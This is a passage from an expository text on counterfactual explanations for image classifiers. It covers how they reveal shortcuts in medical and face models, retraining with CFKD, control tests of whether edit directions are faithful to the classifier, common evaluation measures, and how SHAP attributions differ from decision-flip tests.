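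They also measured how well the classifiers separated sick from healthy patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most biased heart classifier scored 0.98 on images with the same bias as its training data but only 0.58 on balanced ones. Such a drop is a strong warning, but it doesn't show what caused it. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, the classifier may have learned to rely on either, and editing only the pacemaker can show whether the classifier uses it.

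Weng and colleagues edited each image separately, without a shared direction, but their finding is global because it averages the effect over a whole test set. The main limit of their test is that somebody has to name the shortcut first. They also created the correlations themselves, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a known shortcut, but not how often hospital classifiers have one.

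### Finding a shortcut that nobody named

Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, found possible shortcuts by looking at edits. They trained a diffusion autoencoder on medical images without labels, then trained a linear classifier on its semantic codes. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is a global direction, and the method needs no proxy because the classifier's only input is the code.

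Atad and colleagues examined a classifier that detects fractures in CT images centred on a single vertebra. When they edited an image of a healthy vertebra and one of a severely fractured vertebra far in the "healthy" direction, a lung appeared in both. Fractures are more common in the lower back, below the lungs. Atad and colleagues conclude that the edit had in effect moved the vertebra up the spine, to a region where fractures are rare.

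This is a valuable clue because nobody had planted the bias or asked about lungs. But although the direction is global, its meaning was inferred from single images, and two pictures can't show how often the lung appears. The lung also appeared only after a large step, where the generator may be producing images unlike its training data. The bias is easy to test on real images. If the classifier uses position, healthy vertebrae from the lower back should get higher fracture scores than healthy ones from the chest.

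Two more of their findings rest on similar evidence. In one example, an edit meant to change a fracture's severity left the central vertebra unchanged and altered the one above it, even though the label refers only to the central vertebra. In brain scans, clinicians noticed that edits meant to add or remove swelling around a tumour also changed the size of the brain in the image. This suggests that the classifier used the height at which the scan cut through the head. But that classifier scored at most 0.63 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, so it had learned little about swelling.

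In 2025, Bender and colleagues used SCE, the gradient-based method mentioned earlier, to search for multiple distinct counterfactuals for each face given to a blond-hair classifier. Some edits changed the hair colour. Others changed features that distinguish male from female faces, which revealed that the classifier was using gender as a shortcut. A single counterfactual per face could easily have changed only the hair colour and missed this shortcut.

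SCE starts from separate edits, groups their latent directions across the dataset, and ranks the groups by the average size of the change. The resulting explanation is between local and global. The evidence about gender still comes from example pictures, which show that the shortcut exists but not what share of decisions depends on it.

The 2026 fireboat experiment described earlier provides a count for a shared direction, but the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew what to look for.

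### New test data and the worst-served group

Once an analyst suspects a shortcut, the next step is to collect test images for which relying on it would give the wrong answer. Schrodi and colleagues did this by gathering photographs of young bald eagles. An ordinary test set is a poor substitute because it usually contains the same correlation as the training data.

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 test images follow a shortcut and 20 don't. A classifier that is right on 99 percent of the 980 and on 4 of the 20 has an accuracy of 97.4 percent overall but only 20 percent on the exceptions. Researchers therefore divide the images into groups by label and shortcut, such as blond women, blond men, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, and report the lowest group accuracy.

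This requires enough images in each group. In a group of only 20 exceptions, two more correct answers would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that choosing between versions of a model was unreliable when the validation data used to make the choice contained small groups.

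### Retraining on counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also supply the missing training images. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method for this, known as CFKD. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, extended the method. It repeats four steps:

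1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. The search for a "not blond" version of a blond woman may produce a blond man. The teacher labels this picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, and adding it to the training data gives the classifier an example that its shortcut gets wrong. Bender and colleagues write that pictures whose hair did change are also added, with the new label, but their pseudocode adds only the pictures whose hair is unchanged.

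The teacher can be a person who clicks buttons on a web page. This person needs to know what the label means but doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance. For large experiments, Bender and colleagues replace the person with a network trained on data without the shortcut, or with a program that checks whether the edit changed the right part of the image.

CFKD keeps the version of the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals from the validation images that the teacher accepts. If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 at first and 170 after retraining, feedback accuracy rises from 15 to 85 percent. Using feedback accuracy avoids relying on validation accuracy, which the shortcut can inflate, but it can only detect flaws that the teacher can see in the counterfactuals.

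The choice of counterfactuals also matters for retraining. An edit that changes hair colour and gender together turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man. The teacher would correctly accept it, but the training data already contain plenty of dark-haired men, so adding the picture would not weaken the shortcut. Bender and colleagues chose SCE partly to avoid such swaps between large groups. For the same reason, a global direction that mixes the two features, as a g-direction may, would be a poor source of training images.

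### How much retraining helps

The paper that introduced SCE used CFKD to compare methods of generating counterfactuals, with a simulated teacher who knew the right answers. Bender and colleagues tested each retrained classifier on data without the planted shortcut and calculated the share of its errors that had disappeared:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

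If accuracy starts at 60 percent, a gain of 70 percent means that it rises to 88 percent. The gains were:

| Task and planted shortcut | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, copyright tag (ResNet-18) | 69.6% | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Smile, copyright tag (vision transformer) | 30.9% | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% |
| Brightness of a square, background | 93.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% |
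| Cancer in tissue samples, hospital | 22.0% | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% |

Retraining removed most of the errors in two cases but fewer than a quarter in the most realistic case, the tissue samples. When the counterfactuals were poor, retraining sometimes made the classifier slightly worse. A real teacher would make mistakes, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice.

The gain measures overall accuracy, so it can hide a group on which the classifier still performs poorly. Suppose four equally large groups start with accuracies of 99, 97, 20 and 30 percent, and retraining changes these to 95, 93, 40 and 80. Average accuracy rises from 61.5 to 77 percent, a gain of about 40 percent, but the classifier is still wrong about most of the third group. Anyone who corrects a classifier should therefore also report the worst group's accuracy before and after.

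The usual alternatives to CFKD use the groups directly. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, retrains only the network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. If there are images of only ten blond men, a balanced set of four groups has only 40 images, and those ten men have to represent all blond men. CFKD can create many more examples by changing images of blond women into images of blond men. Reweighting also requires someone to label the groups, which means they must already know the shortcut.

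Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with this method and three others, using little training data and very strong shortcuts. CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently, and methods based on explanations generally did better than the rest. This supports CFKD, but both researchers had also worked on the 2025 version, so the comparison isn't independent. They ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by clustering their heatmaps. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups, where an auditor would most need it.

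Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. If nearly all the blond men in the new training data come from a generator, the classifier may learn to detect the generator's faint traces and predict "blond" from them. Feedback accuracy might not reveal this, because the images the teacher judges come from the same generator. Testing the classifier on real photographs of blond men that were kept out of training would reveal it.

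## Testing whether a direction is faithful to the classifier

"The direction adds a moustache" can accurately describe the edited pictures and still be wrong about the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the kind of image the generator tends to draw, or an accident of the search, and that it is often hard to tell which. Control experiments help separate these possibilities. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work, because a direction that fails them needs no further testing.

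### Flip rate on new images

The analyst first measures the flip rate on images not used in the search, with a fixed maximum step. Each edit should start from the regenerated image, so that flips caused by the reconstruction gap aren't counted. A direction fails if its flip rate is much lower on new images than on those used in the search, or if the flip rate rises only near the maximum step, where the generator may be producing faces unlike any real one.

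Images used to choose between directions are also part of the search. Suppose an analyst tries 15 directions on 128 images, and each direction would flip 80 percent of a very large dataset. The standard error on 128 images is 3.5 points, so the best of the 15 will probably appear to flip about 86 percent. Measuring that direction again on other images removes this upward bias.

Sobieski and Biecek's g-directions do well on this test, because each came from one photograph and flipped the classifier's decision on most of the others within a fixed range of steps. Their figures for the best h-directions warrant more caution, because they ranked those directions by flip rate on 128 images.

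### Random directions and class means

Random directions show how many decisions would change under almost any disturbance. The analyst draws perhaps a hundred, gives each the same line search and maximum step as the real direction, and compares the flip rates. If the real direction flips 96 percent of decisions and the random ones typically flip 5 percent, the search has found something that matters to the classifier's decisions. The 96 percent is much weaker evidence if the random directions flip 70 percent, because most scores then probably lie close to the threshold. GCD already scores more than a thousand random perturbations of the source image, so the analyst can calculate the share that change its decision without running the classifier again, but this share covers only that image.

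The difference of class means is a more demanding control. The analyst computes it like the smile vector, but from photographs labelled "old" and "young", so it depends on the labels and not on the classifier. A competent age classifier should respond to it, so a high flip rate is not a problem by itself. The search fails this control if the direction it finds makes the same visible changes as the difference of means and needs the same steps. The direction found may then show only how old and young people differ in the photographs, and the explanation would be much the same for any other competent age classifier.

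Sobieski and Biecek report neither control. The closest published comparison is in the StylEx experiments described earlier, where coordinates chosen for their effect on the age score flipped far more decisions than those chosen because they differed between labels.

### A classifier that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by randomising the model's weights, and the same test works for directions. The analyst repeats the whole search on a copy of the classifier with random weights, or on one trained with shuffled labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing such a check as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy.

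For a network with random weights, the analyst should look at the pictures rather than the flip rate. Such a network still has a score and a threshold, so some latent direction will probably move images across the threshold. If that direction still adds wrinkles and grey hair, the generator produces ageing whatever the classifier has learned, and the same changes are poor evidence about the real classifier.

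This test is especially important for h-directions. Their ranking depends partly on visual distance from the source image, so some of them could stay almost the same after the randomisation. Sobieski and Biecek don't report the test.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a test of a method that edits each image separately. With an untrained network as the classifier, the method made small edits and produced no valid counterfactuals. Yet a separate, trained classifier assigned almost 20 percent of the edited images to a new class. The generating process alone had changed what those images appeared to show, so an analyst can't attribute every recognisable change to the classifier being explained.

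Someone with black-box access can't randomise the classifier's weights, but they can shuffle the scores that GCD recorded for the perturbed images, retrain the proxy, and measure how well the resulting direction flips the real classifier's predictions. The search needs no new queries. This procedure tests whether the proxy learned anything from the scores, which is a weaker question than whether the generator imposes its own changes.

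*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a related test, in which the uncertainty of an explanation should increase as more layers become random. For global directions, the analyst could measure uncertainty by the angles between directions found from different source images. If these angles are no wider for a random network than for the trained one, the agreement between source images must come from the generator or the search.

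### A second classifier

Using a generator doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues note that a classifier's output also has irregular local variations among realistic images, which a search can exploit. Testing the edited images on another network helps detect this, but the result depends on which network the analyst chooses.

One option is a copy of the classifier, trained from different starting weights to reproduce the original's outputs. Another is an independent classifier, trained on the labels for the same task. The results have different meanings:

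| Copy | Independent classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | The edit changes a feature that predicts the label in this kind of data, whether legitimate or a shortcut |
| Flips | Doesn't flip | The original relies on a feature that the other classifier ignores or uses less |
| Doesn't flip | Either | The flip depends on details of the original's weights, as with many adversarial examples |

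An edit that flips only the original classifier and its copy can be an excellent explanation. For example, if one age classifier uses glasses and another doesn't, a faithful direction for glasses should flip only the first. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the edit changes a visible feature, since adversarial examples sometimes work on several networks.

Bender and colleagues test each flip on a copy of the classifier. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that also change the copy's decision. For a smile classifier, the rates were 98.0 percent for ACE, 92.6 for their own method SCE, 91.0 for DiME and 78.0 for FastDiME. For blond hair, they were 80.4 percent for ACE, 97.8 for SCE, 64.1 for DiME and 52.3 for FastDiME. So even on ordinary faces, nearly half of a method's flips can depend on the original classifier's particular weights. The test may favour SCE, because SCE searches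 on a smoothed copy of the classifier made in a similar way to the test copy.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* uses a stricter test, in which a judge checks whether the edited image belongs to the target class. Most of the classifiers assigned the edited images to the target class, but the judge usually didn't. The exception was the only classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, for which the judge assigned about 70 percent of the images to the target class. Sobieski and Biecek haven't published a test of GCD's edits on a second classifier.

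### Equally accurate classifiers and flips without data

A failed transfer can also mean that the second classifier's boundary is further away. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distance can vary. They took features from trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to each set, and searched around every example for a change in its decision within a fixed distance and number of steps.

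On handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracy differed by 1 percentage point had flip rates 65 points apart. On chest X-rays, flip rates were 27 points apart for a similar difference in accuracy. Differences in scale may explain part of these gaps, because all the networks on a dataset had the same search distance, which can be long in one feature space and short in another.

Retraining only the linear classifier, on unchanged features, avoids most of this problem. The flip rate for a film-review classifier still varied by as much as 33 points, although its accuracy stayed the same to the nearest point. For one pneumonia classifier, the flip rate varied by only 6 points. An analyst comparing two classifiers should therefore look at both the flip rates and how far the edit moves each score, relative to the usual spread of that classifier's scores.

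Gemou and colleagues also argue that a flip should end where real data exist. They call a flip supported if the changed feature vector is close enough to its 20th nearest real example of the target class. In one example, the ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and ended at a distance of 11.32. A search that was also pulled towards real 3s succeeded and ended at 6.06. Across the datasets, distance from the boundary was a much better predictor than accuracy of which examples would flip, and adding the distance to real examples improved the prediction further.

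An analyst can therefore also check a global direction by running the edited "old" faces through a feature network and comparing their neighbour distances with those of real old faces. If real old faces are typically at a distance of 6 from their 20th neighbour and the edited ones are at 14, the direction flips decisions by moving faces outside the region where the classifier had training data.

Flips shouldn't be discarded just because they fail this check. Shortcuts often appear in combinations that are rare in the data, such as blond men in a dataset where nearly all blond people are women. An edit that produces a blond man may have few real neighbours and still expose the shortcut. Gemou and colleagues also worked with feature vectors rather than finished images, and they acknowledge that a supported flip needn't correspond to a plausible image.

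### A second generator, or none

Every generator has its own correlations, so a change that appears with two different generators is more likely to matter to the classifier. If one generator's direction adds grey hair and wrinkles, and another's adds grey hair and glasses, grey hair is the best candidate. If the two directions have no visible change in common, at least one of them probably reflects mostly its generator's correlations.

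Sobieski and Biecek repeated their search with StyleGAN-XL and ALAE and compared flip rates and image quality. They didn't compare which attributes changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions agree. Agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness to the classifier if the generators had learned from similar portraits, because both would have learned the same correlations between attributes.

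*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* does not use a generator. Its method identifies the pixels that matter to the classifier in real images of the target class and copies some of their values into the image under study. The paper argues that the most useful image for an audit is one that stays close to the original and that the classifier assigns to the target class, even if it isn't the most realistic. Transferred pixels can leave unnatural edges, which may also affect the classifier's output, so the method works better as a check on a generator than as a complete replacement.

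### Grey hair and wrinkles

Entanglement is the main threat to faithfulness because an entangled direction can pass all these tests. Suppose grey hair and wrinkles nearly always occur together in a generator's training portraits, so the generator adds wrinkles whenever it adds grey hair. Even if the classifier uses only hair colour, the direction found for it will add both. That direction still flips the classifier's decision on new images, beats random directions and disappears when the classifier's weights are randomised. A second generator trained on similar portraits adds the wrinkles too, and a viewer may well report them as the cause.

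The remedy is to change each attribute alone and measure the score. With invented numbers for one face and a threshold of zero:

| Image | "Young" score |
|---|---|
| Regenerated original | 2.0 |
| Grey hair and wrinkles | −0.9 |
| Grey hair only | −0.8 |
| Wrinkles only | 1.9 |

Grey hair accounts for nearly all of the fall. If grey hair alone had instead lowered the score by 0.9 and wrinkles alone by 1.1, neither change would have flipped the decision by itself. Together they would have lowered the score by 2.9, which is 0.9 more than the sum of their separate effects. The classifier would then also be responding to the combination, and an analyst who tested only one attribute would miss this.

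Making the separate edits is the difficult part. Suppose the analyst has labelled images and fits two vectors, *h* and *w*, so that *h*·*z* predicts grey hair and *w*·*z* predicts wrinkles from the latent vector *z*. A direction that changes the predicted hair colour and leaves the predicted wrinkles alone is

$$d = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

If both vectors have length 1 and *h*·*w* is 0.6, then *d* = *h* − 0.6*w*, and *d*·*w* is zero. Scaled to length 1, *d* raises the hair prediction 0.8 times as fast as *h* does, so the same change in that prediction needs a step 1.25 times as long. The formula holds only the predicted wrinkles constant, so the analyst still has to check the finished pictures, by asking people or using a separate attribute classifier.

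*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) summarises such edits as sufficiency and necessity scores for each face attribute. In general terms, the sufficiency of grey hair for "old" is the share of young-classified faces without grey hair that become "old" when they receive it. Its necessity is the share of old-classified faces with grey hair that stop being "old" when they lose it. The two scores can differ widely. For example, adding grey hair might make 80 percent of the young faces "old", while removing it makes only 20 percent of the old faces "young", because the others have wrinkles that are also enough for "old". Both scores depend on how reliable the edits are.

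Sobieski and Biecek don't test attributes one at a time, although their age edits change several per face.

### Limiting the edit to one region

A more drastic way to separate attributes is to forbid changes outside a chosen part of the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a jay that an earlier method turned into a "bulbul". The edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so it was impossible to tell which change had affected the classification. The paper's method, RCSB, produces one counterfactual that changes only the head and another that changes only the body.

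RCSB partly erases the image inside a region and fills it in again with a generative model, using the classifier's gradient to guide the filling towards the target class. Pixels outside the region stay the same. A person can draw the region, or the method can choose it from an integrated gradients map. To do this, the method divides the map into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and adds up the absolute attributions in each. It then keeps the squares with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image, such as 5 percent. When pixels were selected individually, they were too scattered to form a recognisable part.

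On the CelebA-HQ age task, RCSB flipped 99.4 percent of decisions and changed 1.47 attributes per face on average, while GCD flipped 96.0 percent and changed 4.51. RCSB also has white-box access and edits each image separately, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the constraint.

Sobieski and colleagues write that one can now state with certainty whether the new prediction comes from the feathers or the head. This is fair for location, because nothing outside the chosen region changed. But a region can contain several features. A constraint can separate hair from wrinkles on the cheeks, but not the colour of hair from its texture. It also can't isolate a property of the whole picture, such as a yellow tint. When an attribution map chooses the region, errors in the map carry over to the search. If the map misses the feature that the classifier normally uses, the search may flip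 the prediction by changing a different feature.

The earlier test involved restoring part of one edited face. To test a global direction, the analyst can repeat this across the whole dataset and measure a separate flip rate for the mouth, the eyes, the hair and the background.

### When the generator and the classifier pull apart

Methods that guide a generator with the classifier's gradient combine two movements at every step, one towards a natural image and one towards the target class. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, measured how often these oppose each other. Let *v* be the generator's movement and *u* the classifier's. They conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that its cosine is negative. CLEAR then splits *u* into a part along *v* and a part at right angles to it, and reduces only the part that opposes the generator, by the fraction

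$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5}\right)$$

At a cosine of −0.1 it removes 20 percent of the opposing part, and at −0.5 or below it removes all of it.

Conflicts were frequent in all five tasks, which covered faces and pairs of animals, and became more frequent towards the end of generation. However, they were strongest at the start for animals and in the middle for faces, and then weakened. Two unrelated movements would conflict about half the time by this definition, so the frequency alone is not very informative. CLEAR kept between 83.3 and 88.8 percent of the opposing part on average, which suggests that most conflicts were mild.

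For the smile task, Zeng and colleagues compared this with keeping or removing the whole opposing part:

| Opposing part | Flip rate | Attributes changed | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 99.7% | 2.16 | 4.47 | 0.71 |
| Removed in full | 95.6% | 1.63 | 3.66 | 0.64 |
| Reduced by CLEAR | 99.6% | 1.30 | 2.18 | 0.65 |

CLEAR's compromise gives cleaner pictures and still flips almost as many predictions. The cleaner pictures aren't necessarily more faithful, because the reduction, like the filter of Schrodi and colleagues, can weaken a change that would have exposed a shortcut. Zeng and colleagues don't run their method on a randomised classifier, which would help to show how much of each picture comes from the generator. GCD doesn't use such guidance.

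### Planted features

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives the analyst an answer against which to check the explanation. Bender and colleagues did this as part of a broader argument that researchers pay too much attention to realistic images and small changes. They propose three criteria instead:

- **Fidelity**: the change is plausible, and the classifier responds strongly to it rather than to a local irregularity.
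- **Understandability**: only a few meaningful features change.
- **Sufficiency**: the counterfactuals for an image are varied enough to reveal the different features behind its classification.

They measure understandability by the differences Δ between the attributes of the original and the edited image. Sparsity is 1 minus the average size of the smaller differences divided by the largest one. If hair colour changes by 2, skin by 0.4 and beard by 0.2, the sparsity is 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. For sufficiency, they make two counterfactuals of the same image and calculate

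$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

which is 0 when both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions.

The non-adversarial rate and the dominant rate both measure fidelity. The dominant rate divides how often the counterfactuals change the more prominent of two competing features by how often that feature really dominates, so it can slightly exceed 100 percent. In the Square pictures, the prominent feature is the background, which the classifier had learned to rely on. In the tissue data, all the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

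| Dataset and measure | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: flip rate | 100% | 3.4% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| Square: non-adversarial rate | 96.1% | 100% | 28.4% | 36.7% |
| Square: dominant rate | 103.9% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Tissue: flip rate | 53.0% | 56.5% | 93.0% | 77.5% |
| Tissue: non-adversarial rate | 100% | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% |
| Tissue: dominant rate | 64.8% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 64.5% |
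| Smile with copyright tag: flip rate | 94.0% | 34.0% | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| Smile with copyright tag: non-adversarial rate | 100% | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% |

The flip rate does not reliably predict the other two measures. On the tissue samples, DiME had the highest flip rate but the lowest dominant rate. On Square, it flipped nearly a third of the decisions, but none of those flips changed the background, so an auditor would have missed the planted shortcut. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate on Square is based on only the 3.4 percent of images that it flipped.

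SCE's counterfactuals were also much more varied, with a diversity of 95.5 percent on Square, while the other three methods stayed below 2 percent. Bender and colleagues designed SCE to meet criteria they chose themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The dominant rate is their most convincing measure because it depends on a feature they planted rather than on how another network classifies the counterfactual.

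Nobody appears to have published such a test of GCD. It would need two smile classifiers, one trained on faces where a tag accompanies most smiles and one on faces where the tag is equally common with and without a smile. The generator must be able to draw the tag, but its training images should show no link between tag and smile. A faithful direction would add or remove the tag for the biased classifier and leave it unchanged for the balanced one. Repeating the test with a generator trained on the biased images would show how much entanglement adds. If the direction then changes the tag for the balanced classifier too, that change comes from the generator.

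A planted shortcut is usually large or sharply defined. A method that finds a copyright tag may still miss a faint scanner pattern, so finding a planted shortcut is only evidence that the method can find similar features.

### What the usual measures can show

Papers on counterfactual images mostly report a standard set of measures, and few of them bear on faithfulness:

| Measure | Definition | What it measures |
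|---|---|---|
| FID | Distance between the feature statistics of the edited images and those of the originals | Image quality only |
| Split FID (sFID) | The same, but each group of edited images is compared with originals from other groups | Image quality only |
| Face similarity | How closely a face-recognition network's codes for the original and edited face agree | Whether the person stays the same, not faithfulness |
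| Mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) | How many attributes differ between the two faces, according to a separate network | How easy the edit is to read, not faithfulness |
| Correlation difference (CD) | How far the attributes that change together depart from those that vary together in real faces | Whether combinations of changes look natural, not faithfulness |
| COUT | How early the classifier's probabilities change as the original turns into the edited image | Partly faithfulness, since it uses the classifier |

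Ordinary FID gives better scores to edits that change very little, because an edited image almost identical to its original adds almost nothing to the distance. Split FID removes this advantage by comparing the edited images with different originals. FID, split FID, face similarity, MNAC and CD all leave out the classifier's output. A generator that added a realistic moustache to every man could therefore score well on all five, even if moustaches had no effect on that output.

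Entangled edits can even get a better CD. If grey hair and wrinkles go together in real faces, adding both matches the natural pattern better than adding only grey hair. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison for smiles, RCSB changed 1.22 attributes per face and had a CD of 3.22, while DiME changed 2.63 and had a better (lower) CD of 1.82.

COUT subtracts the old class's average probability from the new class's during the transition. Suppose the new class's probability at five evenly spaced stages is 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Its average, measured as the area under the curve through these points, is 0.75. With two classes, the old class's average is 0.25, so COUT is 0.5. If the new class's probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, its average is 0.25 and the old class's is 0.75, so COUT is −0.5, even though both transitions end at the same probability. A low score means that much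 of the visible change had little effect on the decision.

A high COUT doesn't identify the feature responsible, and an adversarial pattern that acts early in the transition would also score well. A high score doesn't guarantee a readable edit either. When Zeng and colleagues applied the classifier to the whole generated image instead of only the editable region, COUT rose from 0.65 to 0.73, but the number of attributes changed rose from 1.30 to 3.07 and FID worsened from 2.18 to 9.74.

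### Banjos from a generator of faces

In one hard case, Sobieski and Biecek used their autoencoder trained on celebrity faces to explain a classifier of everyday objects. Single directions flipped 88 to 91 percent of decisions on pairs such as banjo and acoustic guitar or cowboy hat and sombrero. Sobieski and Biecek take this as evidence that GCD still works on such images.

The result shows that the search can transfer. One direction per task changed most decisions, and the edited pictures stayed fairly close to the originals, with a similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 as measured by a general-purpose image network. The directions may also alter general properties that a model of faces can control, such as colour, contrast or sharpness. If the classifier is more likely to label a hat a sombrero when it is yellower and softer, that is a real and visible fact about the classifier, but a much more modest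 one than the word "sombrero" suggests.

The same figures would fit edits that act like adversarial noise. The pictures change little, the decision changes often, and COUT is only 0.15 to 0.18, compared with 0.30 for GCD's age edits. Transfer from one photograph to the rest doesn't rule this out, because a single noise pattern can fool a classifier on most images. The classifier was also an ordinary ResNet-50, and *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* found adversarial examples for ordinary classifiers instead of images of the target class.

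A generator normally gives some protection against such noise. When Bender and colleagues removed the generative model from SCE on the Square pictures, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1 to 41.4 percent. But that generator was trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier, which is not the case when a face generator is applied to banjos.

Some of the flips may not come from the direction. Banjos and acoustic guitars look alike, so the original class may have had only a small lead, which resizing and regeneration alone could remove. Measuring the reconstruction gap would show how often this happens. Testing random directions would show whether almost any edit is enough, and testing a copy of the classifier with different weights would show whether the flips depend on particular weights. People could also judge whether the edited "guitars" look more like guitars than the original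 banjos did. Sobieski and Biecek report none of these results.

Without them, it is more plausible that subtle noise or general changes in colour and texture caused the flips than that a face generator learned to turn banjos into guitars. The experiment also makes the flip rates for faces weaker evidence of faithfulness. GCD reached a flip rate of about 90 percent even though its generator had hardly any chance to learn the relevant objects, so the 96 percent for age doesn't by itself show that the edits contain the features the classifier uses.

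## Using attribution and global directions on the same classifier

An attribution divides a score among features, while a direction changes features until the decision changes. The two can rank the same features differently and both be right, so an analyst who uses both has to keep track of what each ranking means.

### One small model explained both ways

Suppose a classifier has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its score is

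$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$$

and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The average score is 0. Because the score is a plain sum, a feature's SHAP value is its own term minus the average of that term. For (1, 1), this gives 2 − 1 = 1.0 for *x*₁ and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for *x*₂.

| Input | Score | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ | Score if only *x*₁ changes | Score if only *x*₂ changes |
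|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Removing *x*₁ flips both positive inputs, and adding it flips both negative inputs. Making the same changes to *x*₂ flips none of them. A summary chart would still show *x*₂ as half as important as *x*₁, because their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 and 1.0.

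SHAP correctly shows that *x*₂ moves the score half as much as *x*₁ does, which matters to a hospital that ranks patients by score. The flip test correctly shows that *x*₂ never determines the decision at this threshold. If the hospital raised the threshold from 0 to 1, only (1, 1) would be positive, and removing either feature would flip the decision. The SHAP values would stay the same, because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

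SHAP can also explain the decision, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The SHAP values are then 0.5 or −0.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, which agrees with the flip test. So checking whether two methods explain the same output is useful before concluding that they disagree.

The flip test can also mislead. A direction that lowers both features flips every positive input too, and only editing each feature separately shows that the change to *x*₂ was unnecessary.

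Trained networks have the same gap between moving the score and changing the decision. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and block shape also tended to differ between the animals, while the background and the bend of the body didn't. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded the network's response:

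| Attribute | Median change in score | Decisions flipped | Variance in score change explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 2.49 | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 0.89 | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 0.58 | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bend of the body | 0.61 | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background | 0.52 | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Colour moved the score about a third as much as leg position did but flipped only a sixth as many decisions. The last column shows how much of the change in score a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. Without this column, block shape and the bend of the body would look equally important, because flip rates and average absolute effects can't show whether an attribute pushes the score in a consistent direction. Changing the shape tended to do so, while bending the body pushed the score up or down more or less at random.

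### A scan that the direction misses

In the reverse case, a rare feature decides one prediction. Suppose a classifier calls 1,000 chest X-rays abnormal, 990 of them because of fluid around the lungs. The other ten show no fluid and score high only because a small surgical clip is visible. A direction that removes fluid flips 950 of the 990 and none of the ten. Its flip rate is 95 percent, which does not distinguish the ten scans with clips from the other 40 failures.

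One of the ten patients asks why the classifier called her scan abnormal. Her score is 1.2, and the largest permitted step along the direction lowers it only to 1.1, so the direction doesn't explain her result. LIME might give a coefficient of 2.0 to the patch with the clip and almost nothing to the other patches. The analyst can check this by covering the clip and querying the classifier again. If the score falls to −0.8, and covering a similar patch elsewhere barely changes it, the classifier probably called the scan abnormal because of the clip.

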